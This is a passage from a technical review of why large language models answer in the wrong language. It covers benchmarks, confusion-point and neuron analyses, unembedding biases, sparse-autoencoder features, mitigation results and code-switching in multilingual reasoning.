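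When patching the hidden state at the end of the prompt makes a model start its answer in English, the model may continue in English because of the word it has just written. Alternatively, attention at later tokens may still draw on the patched state. An experimenter could separate these explanations by inserting the first English word into the answer without changing any hidden state. If the model continued in English just as often, the written word would be enough to explain the continuation.

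Srivastav distinguishes steering at the last prompt token, steering only while the model writes, and doing both, but the main results use both. Comparing the first two at the same layer and strength would show how long the initial choice of language lasts without further steering. The output language is probably determined again at each token, with the text so far as one of the strongest cues. A first word in the right language therefore makes that language more likely for the rest of the answer but does not guarantee it.

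## Why models answer in the wrong language

A model in effect chooses its language again at every token, so it can switch to the wrong one at any token. Answering in a language the user did not ask for is called language confusion. It can affect a whole answer, such as an English reply to a Turkish question, or just a single line or word. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a Korean answer by Llama 3.1 8B that contains some Ukrainian words. Translation researchers call the same fault off-target translation, according to *OLA* (2026).

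Some good answers have to mix languages. Bilingual people often do this on purpose, which linguists call code-switching. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions product names such as iPhone, program code in reply to a Chinese question, and lessons that explain a phrase from another language. A program that only counts foreign characters would wrongly treat all of these as errors.

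The right language is also sometimes unclear. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, tested five leading models on 182 conversations in which the user changes language partway through. When the user changed to English, GPT-5 answered in English more than 95 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so less than 8 per cent of the time, because it kept to the language of the earlier conversation. Either policy is defensible, and prompts that mix two languages are even harder. Oh, Yoo and Oh, in *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context*, found that even the best models they tried chose inconsistently between English and Korean.

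### How often it happens

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first standard test, the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. In one half of the benchmark, the prompt is in the language expected in the answer. In the other half, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language. An automatic language identifier checks every line of each answer. The line-level pass rate is the share of answers with every line in the right language, and line accuracy is the share of individual lines in the right language.

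In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) ran the first half of the benchmark on Llama 3 8B, which had no multilingual instruction training. Its pass rate was 99.5 per cent in English, 8 per cent in Hindi and 36.5 per cent on average. A version with multilingual instruction training reached 96.8 per cent.

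Average line accuracy in the original model was 39.9 per cent, hardly above the pass rate. If an answer had five lines and each had an independent 40 per cent chance of being in the right language, all five would be right, and the answer would pass, only about 1 per cent of the time. Unless nearly all answers had a single line, the lines of one answer must therefore mostly be all right or all wrong. This fits the idea that the text written so far is a strong cue to the language.

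In newer models the fault is rarer and usually smaller. Zhang and colleagues had models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, using only sentences whose reference translation contains no Latin letters. The table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one character from the wrong script:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
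|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.27 | 5.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.5 | 12.1 |

Some of the Latin letters may be harmless, since a translator can reasonably leave a name in Latin script where the reference transliterates it. The test also can't detect confusion between languages that share a script. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

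The measured rate of language confusion depends heavily on whether English words count as errors. Choo and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They found that 96.7 per cent of answers were free of confusion when English words were accepted, but only 63.3 per cent were when any English counted as an error.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer mix languages more in the reasoning than in the answer. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, identified the language of each line and measured the mixture by its entropy, which is 0 for a single language. On logic puzzles in six languages, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.07, and a version further trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.23. On Arabic puzzles, this version's reasoning combined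 Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese.

Mixing also rose with difficulty. In the same model, entropy was 0.11 for elementary mathematics and 0.39 for college mathematics. Harder problems probably lead to longer reasoning, and length alone gives the model more chances to switch languages. The final answers stayed closer to the user's language, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training that rewards the answer but doesn't constrain the reasoning.

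### The token at which the language slips

A confusion point is the position of the first token in an unintended language. Nie and colleagues replaced this token in Llama 3 8B's answers with the token that the multilingual version produced for the same prompt. The average pass rate rose from 36.5 to 68.9 per cent, so changing one token fixed about half of the failures. Italian improved from 34 to 86 per cent, but Korean improved only from 23 to 45 per cent.

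This intervention changes only the text, and the model then computes its hidden states from the changed text. It is therefore good evidence that a written word can keep later output in the same language without any lasting change to the model's internal state, a possibility that Qian and Scherrer's transplants into English had left open. The replacement token came from a better model and might also have started a better answer, but its language is the more obvious reason for the improvement. Where the repair failed, the model presumably switched to the wrong language again a little later.

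Zhang and colleagues examined the probabilities at confusion points in Qwen3 8B's translations. They define confusion points slightly more widely, to include positions where a token in another language is among the candidates for random sampling. The wrong-language token ranked first in 56.74 per cent of cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29 per cent.

So a token in the right language nearly always remained a serious candidate. These percentages do not measure whether that token also had the right meaning, because any Korean token would count as right in a Korean sentence.

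Judging by the first percentage, always taking the most probable token would avoid over two fifths of the slips. In practice, it lowered the share of Qwen3 8B's translations with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5 to 4.2 per cent. The comparison is inexact because the first percentage is a share of positions, not of whole translations, and a translation may contain several dangerous positions. Still, the improvement was so small that bad luck in sampling is unlikely to be the main cause.

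### A late failure to leave English

Nie and colleagues then used a trained version of the logit lens to examine Llama 3 8B. They compared Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese answers that stayed in the right language with answers that slipped into the wrong one. For the second group, they examined the states just before the confusion point. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both groups. Tokens of the target language overtook English in the last few layers only in the answers that stayed in the right language.

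The researchers sorted the answers by what the model wrote, so the two groups had to differ somewhat at the very end. Their similarity until late in the model is more informative. But transplants can determine the output language long before the lens shows it, so the missing rise could come from a weak language signal that reached the last token many layers earlier.

Next, they looked for the neurons involved. A neuron here is a unit in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. If $w$ is the wrong-language token, $h$ the state before the layer, $A$ the attention output and $v$ the neuron's contribution, the importance of the neuron is

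$$\log p(w \mid h + A + v) - \log p(w \mid h + A)$$

where the unembedding matrix turns each sum directly into probabilities. By this measure, the most important neurons are concentrated in the final layers. The measure favours that result, though. An early neuron that works by changing what later layers do receives no credit, because the formula skips those layers.

The intervention is stronger evidence. Nie and colleagues set 100 neurons to zero, out of more than 450,000, and chose them in three ways. The table gives average line accuracy over 14 languages other than English:

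| Neurons set to zero | Line accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Those most often important at confusion points | 35.8% |
| Those with the highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Those whose importance fell most after multilingual training | 77.8% |

The ineffective choice is a useful control because it shows that disabling just any 100 important neurons is not enough. The best choice consists of neurons that had pushed towards the wrong-language token and that multilingual training had made less influential. Disabling them adds no information about Arabic or Hindi, so the improvement implies that the model could already produce the right language but something was outweighing it. This is consistent with the top-three figure from Qwen.

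Results ranged from 97 per cent for Portuguese to 40 per cent for Korean. For Korean, either the relevant neurons are elsewhere or the model's tendency to produce the language is too weak to determine the output, even with less competition from other languages.

### Word scores that favour some scripts

For Qwen, Zhang and colleagues propose a cause that comes after the last hidden state. A token's score is the product of the final state $h$ with the token's row $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix, which one can write as

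$$\text{score}_t = \lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u_t\rVert\,\cos\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle between them. A token with a long row gets a high score even if it fits the state less well. Suppose $h$ has length 1. A Thai token with a cosine of 0.33 and a row of length 1 scores 0.33, while a Chinese token with a cosine of 0.30 and a row of length 1.2 scores 0.36 and wins.

If script made no difference, 5 per cent of the tokens in each group would be among the longest 5 per cent of rows. In Qwen3 8B, the share is 10.7 per cent for Chinese and Japanese, 4.6 per cent for Latin script and 0.14 per cent for other scripts such as Thai and Arabic. In Gemma 3 12B, the share for Chinese and Japanese is 0.9 per cent, and these characters appeared in only 0.2 per cent of its translations.

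Row length can be only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues point out that it cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, because both have many long rows. Their results also show that in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, no Chinese or Japanese token has a row in the longest 5 per cent, but the model still wrote Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.38 per cent of its answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew.

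### A Chinese feature before a switch to Chinese

Hidden states look abnormal before a slip, so slips don't come only from a fixed bias in the word scores. *Qwen-Scope*, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Alibaba's Qwen team released in May 2026, includes an example in which a Qwen3 model drifts into Chinese while answering an English prompt. A feature for Chinese text was highly active in the answer, and when the team suppressed it, the model stayed in English.

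The report on the collection also includes a larger experiment, which Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *SASFT*. They collected answers in which five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families unexpectedly switched to Chinese. On average, the Chinese feature's activation rose over the tokens before the switch. This average could rise gradually even if the activation jumped abruptly in each answer, at a different token each time. In either case, the model's internal state was already changing before the first Chinese character appeared.

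To test whether the Chinese feature affects switching, they subtracted a multiple of its direction from the state after the last layer, at the token just before the switch. Larger multiples prevented more switches, whereas subtracting a feature for English had little effect. This confirms that the direction is specific to Chinese, but it is weaker evidence that the feature causes the switch. Because no layers follow, subtracting the direction lowers the scores of Chinese tokens almost directly, which would prevent Chinese output whatever had raised those scores.

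The subtraction also had to be large. Deng and colleagues think this is because similar features are active in earlier layers, and their effects remain after a change to the last layer. When they later trained models to keep these features low, targeting several late layers worked better than targeting one, and targeting a single early layer worked worst. The push towards Chinese seems to build up over several late layers.

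### When meaning outweighs the language

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes unintended language switching as competition between a process that maintains the target language and one that represents the answer's meaning across languages. Switching tends to occur when the meaning process becomes too influential and weakens control over the language. The study identifies small groups of neurons that track the intended language, and fine-tuning only these neurons reduced unintended switching.

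This account is close to the picture from patching, in which a shared concept and an output language sit in one hidden state. It also suggests how a strong concept could produce a wrong word. Take the answer LARGE in a French sentence, and suppose that the meaning adds $3m$ to the score of "large" and $m$ to the score of "grand", because the shared state lies closer to English. The process for French adds $L$ to "grand". The model then writes "grand" only if

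$$m + L > 3m, \qquad \text{that is, if } L > 2m$$

With $m = 1$ and $L = 4$, French outscores English 5 to 3. English outscores French 7.5 to 6.5 if $m$ rises to 2.5, but it also scores higher if $m$ stays at 1 and $L$ drops to 1. An experimenter who sees only the slip can't tell whether the meaning was too strong or the language signal too weak, and would have to measure both.

The contest explains a return to English better than it explains Ukrainian words in a Korean answer, because there is no evident reason why a model trained mostly on English would represent concepts close to Ukrainian. Deng and colleagues also found that strengthening the features of the original language was less effective than weakening those of the intruding one. In the example above, raising $L$ would fix the error, so their result suggests that something beyond the meaning sometimes pushes the model toward the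 intruding language.

Wrong-language answers can reasonably be divided into two kinds of failure. In the first, the model doesn't switch from its default language, as when Llama 3 8B answers a Hindi question wholly in English. In the second, a fluent model chooses a token from another language at one point in its answer, as when it puts a Chinese word in a Thai sentence. Nie and colleagues mostly studied the first kind, while Zhang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues mostly studied the second, so their explanations need not conflict.

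### What the repairs imply

Repairs can also help test why a model answers in the wrong language, but a successful repair does not always identify the cause. For example, banning Chinese characters would keep them out of an answer whatever the reason the model favoured them. Selective repairs are more informative because they work only if the model contains the information they rely on.

*Language Confusion Gate* adds a small network that uses the final hidden state to predict which groups of scripts may come next. It blocks tokens from the Latin group or the Chinese and Japanese group when it predicts that the group does not belong. Choo and colleagues instead changed the model by training it only at confusion points. Among the 16 most probable tokens at each point, they lowered the probability of those that led to the wrong language and raised the probability of the others. Goncharov, Kondusov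 and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, shifted hidden states along a language direction in the last two layers of two small models.

| Repair | Model | Confusion, before and after | Answer quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | Translations with Latin letters: 12.1% to 2.0% | Translation score: 12.1 to 12.1 |
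| Neurons set to zero (Nie and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | Lines in the wrong language: 64% to 22% | Accuracy on an inference test: 46.4% to 44.9% |
| Training on features (Deng and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B | Answers with unexpected Chinese: 0.68% to 0.31% | Accuracy on exam questions: 37.5% to 38.4% |
| Training at confusion points (Choo and colleagues) | Four models | Answers with a language other than the target or English: 3.3% to 0.8% | Average accuracy on ten tests: 58.4% to 58.1% |
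| Steering (Goncharov and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B | Index of mixing with Chinese: 0.64 to 0.03 | Not measured |

The gate's success shows that the final hidden state usually contains enough information to identify the right script, even when a token in the wrong script scores highest. The unchanged translation score also shows that the next candidate in the right script tends to be an acceptable continuation, which the top-three figure could not establish. Correcting for row length during the gate's training reduced the share of Llama 3.1 8B translations containing Latin letters from 5.7 to 2.9 per cent, which supports the explanation from word scores.

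The gate seems to remove some legitimate switches along with many errors. On sentences whose reference translation contains Latin letters, the share of Qwen3 8B's translations with such letters fell from 46 to 26 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in the references. That is about a third lower than the references, though Zhang and colleagues consider the difference small. In a separate check, the gate permitted 87 per cent of the English words that human judges had found natural.

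In a test with eight candidate tokens, three of which led to the wrong language, training at the confusion point also lowered the probability of wrong-language tokens it had not targeted. If each wrong-language token had a separate cause, suppressing three should not have affected the others. The result fits a shared language signal that raises the probability of all of them. Consistent with this, *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models*, another ICML study, found features that change the output language of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Selecting these features by how often they are active on a language worked best overall.

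Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers reduced confusion about as much as Choo and colleagues' method, but it lowered average accuracy from 58.4 to 50.7 per cent. Fixing the fault therefore does not require extensive retraining, as tuning Qwen's last two layers had also suggested. However, when the researchers penalised every English word, their method raised the share of clean answers from 63 to 78 per cent and lowered accuracy by 2 points. They suggest that English is part of how these models reason and store knowledge. Some English words may also have been the most precise terms available.

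Goncharov and colleagues' steering has the largest effect in the table but provides the least evidence about causes. They took English texts, had the second half translated into Chinese, Spanish, Russian or Hindi, and steered the model to continue in English. Continuing in the language of the latest sentence is hardly an error, so the experiment tests control over output language more than a fix for language confusion. The intervention replaces a state's component $p$ along the language direction with $(1+s)p$. Setting $s=-1$ would remove the component, but the best settings for clean English were between −4 and −5, which reverse it and make it three to four times as large. Small changes in $s$ could turn fluent text into endless repetition.

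### Is the content right when the language is wrong?

Patching experiments can change the language of an answer while keeping its concept. Language confusion, in which a model answers in the wrong language, can show whether concept and language also separate without intervention. Most benchmarks cannot show this. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) argues that without an answer in the requested language there is no valid output to evaluate. That is fair for a test of how well a model writes Hindi, but studying this separation requires scoring answers in the wrong language.

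In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 trivia questions in English. Before each question, they put a sentence in another language telling the model to ignore that sentence as irrelevant. After a Hindi sentence, Llama 3.1 8B used Devanagari, the script of Hindi, in 58 per cent of its answers. The other four models used it in at most 1.2 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B never wrote Chinese after a Chinese sentence.

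Adding the Hindi sentence raised the share of wrong answers from 41.6 to 71.0 per cent, as measured by exact match with the expected English answers. The researchers then read the answers in Devanagari. These included 148 cases where the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence. In 120 of them the new answer was also correct but written in Devanagari, as with "Colombia". Counting such answers as right lowers the error rate to 47.0 per cent, so the real increase was 5.4 points.

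So the content survived in about four fifths of the cases. These answers are the naturally occurring counterpart of "limone", which expressed the right concept in a language that the recipient prompt had not requested. But this is an easy case, because many trivia answers are names, and writing a name in another script is much simpler than expressing an idea in another language.

The language switch may not have caused the 28 answers that became wrong either. Llama 3.2 3B lost 5.2 points of accuracy after the same Hindi sentence but wrote Devanagari in only 1.2 per cent of its answers. An irrelevant sentence can evidently cause mistakes even when the model answers in the right language. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B's switched answers with its unswitched ones on equally difficult questions would give a fairer estimate of how switching affects accuracy.

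A model can also answer in the right language but get the content wrong. For example, Llama 2 answered a Chinese question about Canada's capital in Chinese but named the wrong city. So either the content or the language can be wrong while the other is right. In conversations studied by Kim and colleagues, leading models' longer answers were about equally accurate whichever language the model chose, which supports this separation.

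The separation between concept and language breaks down when models reason in several steps. Wang and colleagues restricted three reasoning models to letters from particular scripts while they worked on the logic puzzles. For Hindi puzzles, reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy by 44 to 115 per cent relative to unrestricted reasoning. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the native script gave the lowest accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' gate, which also blocks scripts, lowered the share of programming problems that Qwen3 8B solved at the first attempt by less than a percentage point. However, the gate removes an occasional Chinese character, while the restriction to Hindi script forces every step into a language that the model handles less well.

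Translating "citron" only requires a model to express a concept, but solving a puzzle also requires it to draw each new conclusion from what it has already written. The language of each step can therefore affect the content of later ones. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that on a set of mathematics problems, models free to mix English and Chinese were more accurate than models restricted to one language. The paper traces this mixing to reinforcement learning that rewards correct results, and describes the mixing as a deliberate strategy. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) teach reasoning models to switch languages.

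The comparison does not establish that the switching is "deliberate", because holding a model to one language also removes its preferred token at some steps, which could lower accuracy even if switching had no benefit. Better evidence comes from a small classifier in the same study that predicts whether each possible switch will help. Letting the classifier decide when to switch gave more accurate answers than using a single language on all the datasets. At least some switches between English and Chinese therefore help the reasoning, even though a user who reads only one of the languages would count them as confusion.
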